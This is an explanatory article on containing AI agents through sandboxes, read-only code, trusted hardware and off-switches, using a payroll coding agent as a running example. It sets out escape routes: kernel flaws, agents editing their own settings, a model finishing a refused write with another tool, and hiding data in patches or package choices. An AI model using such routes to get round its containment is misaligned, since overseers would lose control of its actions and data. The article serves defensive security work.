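# Software isolation, read-only protection and hardware off-switches as containment for AI systems

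## What containment means and what a guarantee consists of

In computer security, containment means limiting what a program can affect or reveal, whatever the program tries to do. The subject took shape in the early 1970s, when users trusted to different degrees began to share large computers and operators had to run one user's program without exposing another's data. Engineers now apply the same methods to AI systems, especially to agents, in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and ordinary software carries them out. Writers on AI safety also call this AI boxing, AI confinement or capability control.

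This work draws on four older protections. A sandbox lets a program run but restricts the files, network and devices it can reach. Read-only protection prevents programs and people from changing approved code unless they have special authority. Compilation turns the source code that people write into machine instructions that are hard for people to read, so a developer who ships only the compiled form keeps the source private. A hardware off-switch stops a system from running, whatever its software does. How far each protection limits a capable AI depends on exactly what the protection prevents and what conditions must hold for it to work.

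Everyday practice falls well short of the advice. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, reports an informal survey of 68 people who use such agents. Fewer than 40% run them in a sandbox, a result Prasakis treats as anecdotal.

### The parts of an AI system, and a running example

A language model on its own has no way to act. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and returns a probability for each possible next token. It has no side effects and keeps nothing between calls. What the function computes depends on the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a neural network responds to its input. Conventional code loads the weights and does the arithmetic. The harness is the ordinary software around this that turns the model's output into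 actions and returns the results. It acts through tools, which may write files or fetch web pages. One such tool, the shell, runs any typed command. All of this runs on a host machine, whose kernel (the core of the operating system) controls memory, files and devices for every program.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how these parts work together. The harness combines the user's request, the session history and a description of the available tools into one text and sends it to the model, which returns more text. If that text contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result and sends the longer text back. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the harness reaches a set number of steps.

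The model acts only through the harness, so the harness is an obvious place for an engineer to add a check. But when the harness runs a shell command, the resulting program makes its own requests to the kernel, known as system calls, which don't pass through the harness. A check that covers everything has to be at the kernel or below it.

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to repair a fault in its payroll software. The weights are stored in a data centre on accelerator servers, which are computers with chips specialised for neural-network arithmetic. The harness runs elsewhere, in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor keeps it separate from the other virtual machines on the same hardware. The virtual machine holds a copy of the payroll source code and its tests. Over the network, it can reach only the accelerator servers and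 a public registry of software packages.

This set-up is ordinary. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, describes commercial coding agents that run each task in a separate cloud sandbox with its own snapshot of the files, network restrictions and resource quotas. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for code that agents run, lists the same activities (editing files, installing packages, running tests and calling network services) and treats network access as both necessary and dangerous.

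In this example, the model's weights are in a different building from the virtual machine where it acts, so isolating the virtual machine does not contain the weights, and cutting its power leaves the model running. The packages are programs that strangers wrote, and some run as soon as the agent installs them, so untrusted code enters by a route that the company has approved.

### Three aims that come apart

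Containment can refer to at least three aims. The first is to limit a system's effects on the outside, so that an agent does not delete the host's files or attack someone else's server. The second is to keep information in, so that payroll code, for example, stays in the virtual machine. The third is to keep the system's own code as it was when someone approved it, which engineers call code integrity.

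A virtual machine with an unrestricted network connection protects the host well but protects secrets badly, because one upload can take the payroll code out and leave the host untouched. Prasakis builds the sandbox around this difference, with one boundary on the host side that protects the host's files and another on the network side that must protect both the data inside the sandbox and the outsiders a hostile agent might attack.

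Cutting the network connection would help with secrecy but not with code integrity. In the running example, the harness lives in the same virtual machine as the commands it runs, so a command can rewrite the harness unless something else prevents it. Li and colleagues tested three widely used coding agents and found that each could write to its own settings file in its most permissive mode, though they did not test whether the program then adopts the change. Pirch and colleagues note that some general-purpose agents go further and modify their own code as an advertised feature.

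The reverse case is just as easy to construct. A harness on read-only storage will not change, but it can still carry out a command that sends the payroll code to a stranger.

### Confinement, the reference monitor and two design rules

Lampson (1973) gave the classic statement of the secrecy aim in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagined a customer running a service program written by someone else. Even if the customer has blocked all unauthorised access, the service can still compute the wrong thing or pass the customer's data to the service's owner. Wrong results at least leave the customer with evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves none. The confinement problem is to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. This definition does not require the program to still work once confined.

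Lampson's rule of total isolation, under which a confined program cannot call any other program, is sufficient for confinement. It is impractical because it must forbid even innocent-looking requests to the operating system, which can carry information out. The information can leave through storage, through legitimate outputs such as a bill, or through covert channels, which are things nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the machine. Transitivity is a more usable rule. If a confined program calls a program that the customer does not trust, the called program must be confined too. Trusting a program here means only believing that it will not leak the data or help a confined program leak it.

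The coding agent breaks total isolation at its first step, when the harness calls the accelerator servers, and again whenever it fetches a package. Other organisations run both services, so the company cannot confine them and has to trust them. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, but coding agents commonly do. In the three products that Li and colleagues tested, notes that an agent saved in one session reappeared in the model's input in the next.

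A year before Lampson's note, a panel working for the US Air Force had taken up the neighbouring question of access. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. As Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, explained, the hard case was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run programs of their own. The panel's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised references. One can picture the list as a grid, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write". Anderson attached three conditions:

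1. The mechanism must always be invoked, so that no reference goes unchecked.
2. It must be tamper-proof.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

A Honeywell computer of the period did not meet these requirements. Its hardware held each user's program to its own region of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor, but the check did not always run, because the hardware suspended it while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which Anderson considered far too many to analyze completely.

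Anderson concluded from this that a program the monitor does not check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. Engineers now call that apparatus the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For the coding agent, it includes the hypervisor, the processor, the software that filters network traffic, and whatever tools the administrators use to change these. The model should not be part of it. A scheme that works only while the model behaves well includes the model in its trusted computing base, so it is not containment.

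By that standard, an instruction in the prompt is not containment. Li and colleagues checked prompt rules, such as a request to stay in one directory, against Anderson's three conditions and found that they fail every one. The model may not follow the rule, hostile text in the same input can override it, and nobody can verify in advance what a neural network will do with it. Checks outside the model did better, and host sandboxes met all three conditions. The verdict on sandboxes looks generous, because Li and colleagues counted a defence as verifiable if someone can check its policy in advance. Anderson wanted people to be able to check the mechanism that enforces the policy, and many sandboxes rest on a general-purpose kernel much larger than the system he rejected.

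In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) turned experience of this sort into design principles, two of which matter most for agents. Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance.

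Current agents do poorly on both. Li and colleagues describe coding agents that by default act with the full authority of the developer who started them, even when a task such as fixing a payroll fault doesn't require access to that developer's e-mail. They also found that all three products reload a saved session without checking who wrote the record, a lapse of mediation during recovery. Some of these failures are careless and fixable, but others are not, because least privilege presupposes that someone knows what the job requires. *Sandlock* points out that whether a step is acceptable can depend on the details of a command the model has only just composed, which no list written in advance could have covered.

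### The form of a guarantee

An engineer who says that a sandbox is secure has not yet said anything that could be checked. A guarantee has a definite form:

If assumptions A1, A2, …, An hold, then event E cannot occur.

For the payroll agent, E might be "a program in the virtual machine changes a file on the host". The assumptions would then include that the hypervisor has no exploitable flaw, that the processor separates memory as its manual describes, and that nobody has configured a shared folder that the program can write to. E does not mention the network, so the guarantee would still hold if the agent uploaded the payroll code.

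Under a guarantee of this form, E can happen only if at least one assumption is false or the reasoning from the assumptions to the conclusion is faulty. If the reasoning is sound, the probability of E is at most the sum of the probabilities that each assumption is false. Ten assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being false, therefore allow up to a 10% chance of E. A long list of assumptions weakens the guarantee, and unwritten assumptions are worse. Anderson wrote down the assumptions behind the reference monitor: the system identifies its users correctly, someone guards the building and the communication lines, and the hardware works.

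Guarantees of the same form can have very different support, and three grades are enough to sort them.

The weakest is "tested", which means that people tried to bring about E and failed. Anderson had little faith in this. The Air Force had used "tiger teams", groups of experts who tried to break into its systems, and their results depended heavily on who was on the team. No team had failed, but if one had, the only honest conclusion would have been that the system's security was unknown. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the underlying reason, which is that security is a negative requirement, so establishing it requires showing that every possible threat has been anticipated.

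A guarantee is "argued" when someone has explained why each route to E is closed. Prasakis, for example, argues that a program in the virtual machine deals with its own small kernel, so to reach the host it would first have to get through the software that runs the virtual machine. Lampson's claim that confinement is possible is also argued in this sense. It rests on six examples of leaks, meant to cover every possibility Lampson could think of. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

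The strongest grade is "proved", which means that the conclusion follows mathematically from the assumptions. Often a computer checks each step of the proof, as with the policy engine in *Tether* (2026), a monitor for agents that work through a command line. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) shows clearly what such a result covers. Its monitor allows or denies each action that the model proposes, and the theorem holds for every sequence of proposals, without assuming anything about how the model behaves. The theorem does assume that every effect passes through the monitor and that the monitor receives a correct description of each one. The second assumption is hard to satisfy for shell commands, because the text of a command often does not reveal which files it will touch.

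A proof leaves doubt only about its assumptions, and some assumptions are better supported than others. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a weakest-link rule for sandboxes used as test environments, under which a claim about deployment is no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. The same rule applies to containment. If a property of a monitor has been proved but the monitor runs on a kernel that has only been tested, the guarantee is only as strong as the kernel's testing.

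### Accidents and adversaries

Suppose one assumption is false because the hypervisor contains a flaw that only a very unusual sequence of requests will trigger. An ordinary program could run for decades without producing that sequence, but a program that searches for weaknesses might find it in an afternoon in the same sandbox.

A guarantee needs a threat model, a statement of what an adversary is assumed able and unable to do. In 1972, Anderson blamed the weakness of commercial systems on the lack of one. Their designers had assumed a benign environment in which violations were accidents, and had built controls to contain accidents. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that features for preventing mistakes can be good enough that any breach is probably deliberate, but they did not count those features as security.

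Agents do not fit neatly on either side of this line. An agent may misread its task, follow hostile instructions planted in a web page or a package (prompt injection), or pursue a goal that its developers did not intend. Prasakis treats the agent as an adversary with full control of everything inside the sandbox, whatever the reason for its behavior. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise says that threat models for capable agents must include deliberate, goal-directed attempts to escape.

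One result from Li and colleagues suggests that this caution is justified even without malice. In one product, the file tool refused to write outside the permitted folder, and in most runs the model then completed the same write with another tool. Nobody had attacked the model, and it had no evident purpose beyond finishing the task. The refusal would have stopped an accidental write, but it did not stop a model that kept trying other ways to finish the task, which for containment purposes is already a search for a way around the restriction.

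The table sets out the four protections in these terms, with the assumption that carries most of the weight in each.

| Protection | Promise | Aim it mainly serves | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The program cannot reach files, devices or network addresses outside a permitted set | Limiting effects; keeping information in, as far as the network rules allow | The kernel or hypervisor that enforces the boundary has no flaw that the program can exploit |
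| Read-only code | The code that runs is the code that someone approved | Keeping the system's own code unchanged | The program cannot reach the mechanism that blocks changes, or the authority to approve new code |
| Compiled program without source | Outsiders cannot readily learn how the program works or alter it to their purpose | Keeping information in, namely the program's own design | Working out the machine instructions costs more effort than an adversary can spend |
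| Hardware off-switch | The system stops when someone operates the switch, whatever its software does | Limiting effects from that moment on | Every running copy depends on hardware that the switch controls, and someone operates it in time |

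## How sandboxes separate a program from its host

Suppose the payroll agent runs a test script that opens a source code file and then connects to the package registry. Without a sandbox, both steps are system calls to the host's kernel, which checks that the user who started the script has permission and then carries them out. Every sandbox changes how these calls are handled, but designs differ in which software handles them and how much of the host's kernel the script can still reach.

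### Containers

A container is an ordinary process on the host with a restricted view of the machine. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) lists the Linux kernel features that create this view. Namespaces give the process its own set of user names, process numbers and network interfaces. Control groups cap its use of processor time and memory. A changed root directory hides the rest of the host's files. A system-call filter, seccomp-bpf, blocks any call not on an approved list. Agache and colleagues consider this filter the most important security boundary of the four.

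When the script opens its file, the filter checks the type of call and its raw arguments. It cannot check the file name, which is stored in the script's memory. If the filter allows the call, the kernel's ordinary file code looks up the name in the container's directory tree and returns the file. Some sandboxes add Landlock, a Linux feature that checks each path against a set of rules. The network connection works similarly. The kernel's ordinary network code opens it on the container's virtual interface, and firewall rules on the host determine which addresses it can reach.

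Containers slow programs very little because the host's kernel does the same work as it would without them. In *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), opening and closing a file took 2.40 microseconds in a container and 2.04 without one.

The whole shared kernel, however, belongs to the trusted computing base. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and the filter can only block those that the program doesn't need. Agache and colleagues report that a trivial Linux program needs 15, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. A coding agent that runs compilers and package managers will need closer to 224. Any flaw in the kernel code that handles the allowed calls could let the program escape, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on clusters of servers, points out that one such flaw is enough.

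Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw disclosed in April 2026 after AI-assisted analysis, had existed since 2017 and allowed an ordinary user to take full control of a machine. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) reports that this was possible even from inside a container. The assumption that the kernel had no exploitable flaw was therefore false for nine years, despite heavy testing.

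This kind of sandbox is still used because it is convenient. Prasakis notes that the sandboxes built into the main AI companies' coding agents rely on the host's kernel or a language runtime, not a separate kernel. One reason to use such sandboxes is speed. *Sandlock*, which uses the kernel's filters without the rest of the container machinery, is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds because an agent may run Python code that finishes in 50. It is also designed to hold back a program's changes to files until someone previews them and chooses whether to keep them.

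### A second kernel in user space

gVisor, which Google uses in its serverless computing service, puts another kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary process that reproduces the behaviour of Linux. Young and colleagues traced how it works. When the script tries to open its file, gVisor intercepts the call and passes it to the Sentry. The Sentry can't open host files itself, because a filter on the Sentry blocks that call. It asks a separate helper process, the Gofer, which opens the file if the rules permit and hands back the open file. From then on the Sentry can read and write the file by making its own calls to the host.

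The Sentry handles the connection with its own complete set of network code. It builds the packets and puts them on a virtual network device, so the host's kernel forwards the packets without handling the script's request to open a connection.

In the version that Young and colleagues studied, the Sentry offered programs 211 of Linux's 319 system calls while using only 55 host calls itself. gVisor's engineers had designed the file and network code to avoid two kinds of host calls that attackers often exploit, those for opening files and those for creating sockets. A program that exploits a flaw in the Sentry therefore gains control of a process that can do fairly little. To reach the host, it must exploit another flaw, either in the kernel code behind those 55 calls or in the Gofer.

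gVisor adds a lot of overhead to each call. Opening and closing a host file took 518 microseconds, 216 times as long as in a container, and large downloads were 2.8 times slower. gVisor (2021) put the overhead of intercepting one call at about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a native call. These measurements are old, and gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) has since introduced a faster way to intercept calls.

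For agents, most of this overhead is small compared with the model's response time. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while each model response took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Sequential file reads were 20 to 40% slower. The overhead is more noticeable in work with very many small file operations. At the 2019 rate, a build of the payroll software that opened 10,000 files would spend about five seconds opening them, instead of 0.025 seconds.

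A re-implemented kernel can also differ from the original in ways that break programs, and *Sandlock* lists this as a drawback for build tools. This has become less of a problem. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three current agents in gVisor, along with web browsers and a container system inside the sandbox. One of the agents ran as root, the account with full authority over a Linux system, but that authority covered only the Sentry's imitation of Linux, not the host.

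### Small virtual machines

In a virtual machine, the script's calls go to the virtual machine's own kernel, called the guest kernel. The processor runs the guest directly, at close to full speed, until the guest needs something from outside the virtual machine. Control then passes to the hypervisor. On Linux, the hypervisor consists of KVM, which is inside the host's kernel, and a virtual machine monitor, an ordinary process that imitates devices such as disks and network cards.

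Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor that Amazon wrote to run many customers' programs on one server. When the script opens its file in a Firecracker machine, the guest kernel handles the call using its own file system. If the contents aren't already in memory, the guest kernel requests numbered blocks from its disk, and Firecracker, which emulates that disk, has the host read them from storage. Agache and colleagues chose this design because file systems are large and complex, and passing only blocks keeps the guest away from much of the host's kernel. Because the host never handles the file's name, it cannot forbid access to a single file, so the company has to decide beforehand what goes on the disk.

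The connection likewise starts in the guest kernel, which passes packets to a virtual network card. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a design without this card, in which the script's request travels over a direct channel to a proxy on the host. The proxy looks up the destination's address and checks it against a list. If the destination is not listed, the proxy waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. The agent's edits to the payroll code come back as a patch. A program on the host must approve the patch file by file before anything changes in the company's own copy.

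A full virtual machine monitor is a large program. QEMU, the usual choice on Linux, had more than 1.4 million lines of code and over 40 emulated devices when Agache and colleagues compared it with Firecracker. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines and supported only disks, network cards, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. KVM added another 120,000 lines to either. Firecracker also leaves scheduling, memory management and storage to the host's Linux kernel, which Agache and colleagues accept makes the trusted computing base larger than it could have been.

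Imitation devices are the obvious weak point in this design. The guest writes its requests into shared memory, and the monitor has to interpret them correctly, including requests that no normal kernel would make. A mistake can let the guest run its own code inside the monitor's process. Firecracker reduces this risk partly by having few devices, which leaves less code that could contain a flaw. It also has a second barrier, the jailer, which confines the monitor to a nearly empty directory and 24 kinds of system call. Ghosh's first version runs Firecracker without the jailer, which gives up part of that barrier.

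Speed used to be the main argument against virtual machines, which typically took seconds to start. Firecracker starts running the guest's program in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory per machine. Kata Containers, which suits companies that already use containers, similarly runs each group of containers in a light virtual machine with its own kernel. At the time of Agache and colleagues' comparison, Kata used QEMU, so its monitor was much larger than Firecracker's. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends either gVisor or Kata for agents that run code they have generated, with a new sandbox for each session so that nothing carries over from one user to another.

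### Isolation inside a single process

A sandbox can also isolate code within a single process, without relying on the kernel. In software fault isolation, a compiler or rewriting tool adds instructions around a program's memory accesses and jumps to keep them inside an assigned region. A checker can inspect the finished code before it runs. WebAssembly, an instruction format first used in web browsers, has similar isolation built in. A WebAssembly program refers to memory only by position within its own block, and the runtime (the software that executes the program) stops any access beyond the end of that block.

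WebAssembly has no instruction for a system call. To open the payroll file, the script has to call a function supplied by the runtime. That function checks whether the path lies in a permitted directory and, if so, makes the system call. If the runtime supplies no function for opening connections, the script cannot open one. This is a direct form of least privilege, because the script can act on the outside world only through the functions the runtime supplies.

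Calls across this boundary can be fast, since they are function calls and need no switch to another process or kernel. The program itself runs more slowly because of memory checks and less efficient code. The trusted computing base consists of the compiler or checker, the runtime, every supplied function and the host's kernel. If the runtime has a flaw, the program gains whatever authority the surrounding process has.

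Agache and colleagues rejected language-level isolation for Amazon's service for two reasons. Running several customers' programs in one process makes it hard to defend against attacks such as Spectre, which exploit the way processors execute instructions before finishing the checks on them. Language-level isolation also does not support ordinary Linux programs, which customers wanted to run. The second objection applies to the payroll agent, which has to run whatever compilers and packages the software needs. WebAssembly suits a single narrow tool better than a whole development environment. Only two of the 22 agent sandboxes that Prasakis lists depend on a language runtime.

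*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* compares Docker, gVisor and Firecracker, placing them on a spectrum by how much work each moves out of the host's kernel. The table lists what remains shared in each design and what a program would have to defeat to escape.

| Sandbox | What the host's kernel still does for the program | What stands between the program and the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Everything, including interpreting file names and connections | The host kernel code behind every permitted call |
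| gVisor | Opens files through the Gofer, reads and writes them, forwards packets, supplies memory and processor time | The Sentry, then the host kernel code behind a short list of calls |
| Firecracker | Reads and writes disk blocks, forwards packets, supplies memory and processor time | KVM and a few imitation devices; for a flaw in a device, then the jailer and the host kernel code behind 24 calls |
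| WebAssembly | Whatever the supplied functions ask for | The compiler, the runtime and the supplied functions, then any sandbox around the process |

### Protecting a virtual machine from its host

All of these designs protect the host from the program, whereas a trusted execution environment uses hardware to protect a program, or a whole virtual machine, from the host. In an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor can read and change anything in the guest's memory, so whoever controls the hypervisor controls the guest.

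*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's version prevents this. A small security processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, where the hypervisor cannot read it. The controller encrypts data leaving the chip and decrypts data entering it. Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from swapping two encrypted pages or restoring an old one, so the hardware also keeps a table of which page belongs to which virtual machine and checks it on each relevant memory access. Intel's TDX and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) have the same purpose.

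The script's two calls take the same route as in any other virtual machine. The guest kernel handles the file in encrypted memory, but the host still controls the disk and the network, so the guest has to encrypt whatever it stores or sends. The hypervisor can also still pause or end the guest at any time. AMD did not design the system to prevent this, because encryption cannot keep a machine running when its owner turns off the power.

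The hardware also provides attestation, signed evidence of which software was loaded. As the virtual machine starts, the security processor computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of its initial contents and signs a report containing that hash. The signing key is derived from secrets that AMD set in the chip during manufacture. Someone elsewhere can check the signature against AMD's certificates and compare the hash with the one they expect. Asad and colleagues stress that attestation identifies the software but doesn't show how it will behave. Approved software that contains a flaw or a hidden back door would still pass the check.

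AMD's guarantee holds only if AMD made the chip honestly and kept its root keys secret, the security processor's firmware (its built-in software) has no exploitable flaw, the cryptography is secure, and whoever houses the machine does not physically tamper with it. The guarantee does not require trusting the hypervisor, the host's operating system or the cloud company's administrators.

Putting the payroll agent in such an environment would by itself do little to contain it. The environment would hide the agent's memory from the company's own monitoring tools and leave the agent's access to the outside much the same. The hardware helps containment when it protects whatever is guarding the agent.

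### Airlock

*Airlock*, a November 2026 paper by Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft, uses it in this way. The paper starts from evidence that software boundaries have not held. Agents have escaped from containers and virtual machines through bugs and bad configuration, and other researchers have documented flaws in gVisor's network code. The paper also notes that a supervisor (the program that checks and logs an agent's requests) is only as safe as the boundary between it and the agent, because an agent that breaks through can switch off the checks and rewrite the log.

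Airlock puts the agent and its tools in one protected virtual machine and the supervisor in another. Modified Arm firmware lets the agent's machine share memory only with the supervisor's machine. The agent's machine has no disk or network card that it can use independently, only a file device and a socket device that the supervisor's machine operates.

When the script opens its file, the kernel in the agent's machine writes a request into the shared memory. A policy engine in the supervisor's machine checks the path, and if the policy allows it, the supervisor's machine performs the operation and returns the data. Because the request names a file, the policy can forbid one file and permit another in the same directory, which Firecracker cannot do. The drawback is that code in the supervisor's machine has to interpret a hostile guest's file requests, which are much more varied than requests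 for disk blocks. Agache and colleagues avoided this in Firecracker by having the guest request disk blocks instead.

When the script connects to the registry, a small process in the agent's machine catches the call and forwards it to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of web request, opens the connection on its own network card and relays the data. Passwords and access keys stay in the supervisor's machine. The agent has only fakes, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones in requests to approved destinations. Before a new encrypted web connection opens, a record of it must reach an append-only log outside the computer. Records of file operations are sent in batches, every two seconds by default.

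The threat model is severe. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the adversary controls everything in the agent's machine, including its kernel, and that the host's operating system and hypervisor may be helping. Under that threat model, they argue that four things still hold:

- File and network requests remain subject to the policy.
- The agent cannot read the real credentials.
- The host cannot read or alter the traffic between the two machines.
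- The agent cannot change or prevent the log.

If someone later takes over the supervisor's machine, the first two guarantees fail. But log entries already stored outside that machine remain intact, and only records of the last few seconds of file operations, unencrypted web requests and name lookups can be lost.

All this depends on the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine working correctly. That machine runs a full Linux kernel, so the trusted computing base still contains many lines of code. However, the part that the agent can send requests to has shrunk to two devices and a few firmware calls. Someone must also write a sensible policy, and anyone relying on the attestation must have the right hashes to compare.

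The exclusions include physical attacks, flaws in the hardware or firmware, denial of service, wrong answers from the agent, and misuse of a remote service that the policy allows. Stored data needs separate protection against someone restoring an old copy. The design reduces covert channels between the agent and the host but does not eliminate them.

No commercial processor with Arm's protected mode was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues measured speed on a development board that emulated the mode in software. They call the results a best-effort approximation. They ran 12 agent tasks six times each, with the same model, and compared Airlock with the standard arrangement, in which the agent and supervisor share one protected machine. Airlock increased the mean time per task by 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Waiting for the model took more than 70% of the time in both arrangements.

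The 7% figure depends partly on luck, because the agent takes a different number of steps each time. Airlock was 4% faster on disk-heavy tasks, where the agent happened to average 7.7 steps instead of 8.7. Local processing time per step is a steadier measure, and it rose by 28%. Abdollahi and colleagues did not check whether the agent's answers were correct in either setup.

Bulk data transfer slowed the most, with socket throughput falling by 51 to 70%, though it stayed above 4 gigabits per second. Very short messages were slightly faster. File operations were at most 14% slower, except that throughput fell by 35% for writes that must reach the disk before the program continues. The external log added about a quarter of a second to each new connection and brought the mean task time to 95.0 seconds. These slowdowns are modest for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model.

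### Attacks on the protected hardware

Airlock's threat model excludes physical attacks, which have become cheap since 2025. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's memory and its processor. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They used the device to extract the secret attestation keys of Intel machines whose status was fully trusted and up to date, which let them sign reports for software running with no protection. They also passed off attestation from another computer's Nvidia chip as their own, and extracted keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

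According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a major root cause of both this attack and another called Battering RAM is that the processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise it when it recurs. Fixing this requires new hardware. AMD plans no mitigation because its guarantee never covered physical attacks, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats physical attacks as out of scope.

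The manufacturers are right that their stated guarantees have not failed. The attacks violate the assumption that nobody tampers with the machine, and how much this matters depends on who has the machine. The payroll agent cannot install a device in a server, and *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist these attacks better than other sites. The risk is greater when a company wants to prove to outsiders that its agent is contained, because the company owns the hardware and could tamper with it. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a booking website could use attestation to verify that a request comes from an agent confined by Airlock. They intend the design for laptops and phones as well as servers, so if the agent ran on a laptop, the website would have to trust the laptop's owner not to open the case.

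*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a method that uses software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips. The false assumption in this case was that the security processor's firmware had no exploitable flaw. Software attacks are more worrying for containment than attacks that need physical access, because a program that has already broken out onto the host can attempt them.

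### Why fewer assumptions make a stronger sandbox

If the payroll agent's sandbox works correctly, the script can open files in its own copy of the source code and connect to the registry, but it cannot access the host's other files. This guarantee does not cover what the script sends to the registry or what leaks through covert channels.

All the sandboxes described here make roughly this promise, so how strong each one is depends on its assumptions. Nobody can show that these assumptions are true without a mathematical proof, such as the one for the small kernel seL4. Otherwise, engineers can only reduce the number of assumptions or make each one smaller and easier to check. For example, assuming that a few emulated devices contain no exploitable flaw is a smaller assumption than assuming the same of most of the Linux kernel.

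A sandbox's safety depends on which code the program can reach as well as how much, so lines of code are only a rough guide to how much trust the sandbox requires. Old code that millions of programs use every day may be safer than new code a tenth as long. Agache and colleagues cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in the most frequently used paths, and in their experience those are largely the paths that a virtual machine monitor uses.

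Layers help because an attacker must get through all of them to escape. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in gVisor's Sentry and the same chance of finding one in the host code behind it. If the two are independent, the chance of escape is 1%. But an attacker skilled enough to find one flaw is more likely to find the next. If success against the Sentry raises the chance of success against the host to 50%, the chance of escape is 5%. A second layer therefore adds less protection against a capable AI that searches for flaws than against a program that triggers one by accident.

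New protections can also replace one assumption with another. Airlock depends on the chip maker's firmware and keys instead of the host's operating system and hypervisor. This gives better protection against an agent that is more likely to break the hypervisor than the firmware, but less protection than it appears to against an owner who wants to forge the evidence.

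## What passes through a working sandbox

The payroll agent's sandbox has three openings. The harness exchanges text with the accelerator servers, the agent downloads packages from the registry, and the finished patch goes back to the company. Closing any of them would stop the agent from doing its job. A sandbox that works as designed still lets through everything its policy permits, so these openings determine what the agent can leak or damage.

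A policy usually permits more than its author intended. An agent allowed to connect to the package registry can choose which package to request. If the registry offers a million packages, each choice can convey up to log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, to anyone who can see the requests. Thirteen ordinary downloads can therefore convey a 256-bit encryption key, and a firewall that enforced the policy perfectly would allow all of them.

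### Storage, legitimate and covert channels

Lampson divided the ways in which a confined program can leak information into three classes.

A storage channel is anything the operating system stores that the confined program can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. Files are the obvious example, but a file's state can also carry information. If a system refuses to open a file that another program is using, each attempt to open it can convey one bit, whatever the file contains. A package service that accepts uploads from one sandbox and serves them to another is also a storage channel.

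Legitimate channels are the outputs that a program is supposed to produce, such as the bill in Lampson's example. Restricting the bill's format can limit the hidden information it carries to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it entirely is much harder. The payroll agent's patch can hide far more than a bill can. If the patch contains 256 places where either of two names or phrasings would work equally well, those choices could encode a 256-bit key, and the patch would still repair the fault.

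Covert channels include the load on the machine. In the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov singles out timing channels, which carry information by when something happens instead of what happens.

Lampson thought an operating system could close storage channels by fairly simple means, such as giving the confined program its own copy of a file so that the file's owner can't tell when anyone reads it. The hard part is finding all the storage. For the other two classes he proposed masking, a rule that the caller, not the confined program, determines everything that goes into the channel. The caller would work out the bill from published prices, and the operating system would hold the program's use of the machine to a pattern the caller had specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity.

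Masking works for a bill, which the customer can calculate, but not for a patch. The company uses the agent because it doesn't know what the patch should contain, so it can't dictate the contents in advance. An automatic formatter could remove the agent's choices about layout, but the agent would still choose the names, comments and structure of the repair. Any agent useful for open-ended work therefore keeps some capacity to send hidden information through the legitimate channel.

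### How much can leave, and how fast

Lampson mentioned a cheaper course for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to put a bound on the capacity of the covert channels. The same reasoning works for any channel. Capacity is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a channel can carry information reliably, so

information leaked ≤ capacity × duration.

With several channels, the capacities add up, so the bound becomes (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) × T. It does not depend on how clever or hostile the program is, but it is reliable only if the list of channels is complete and each capacity has been measured correctly.

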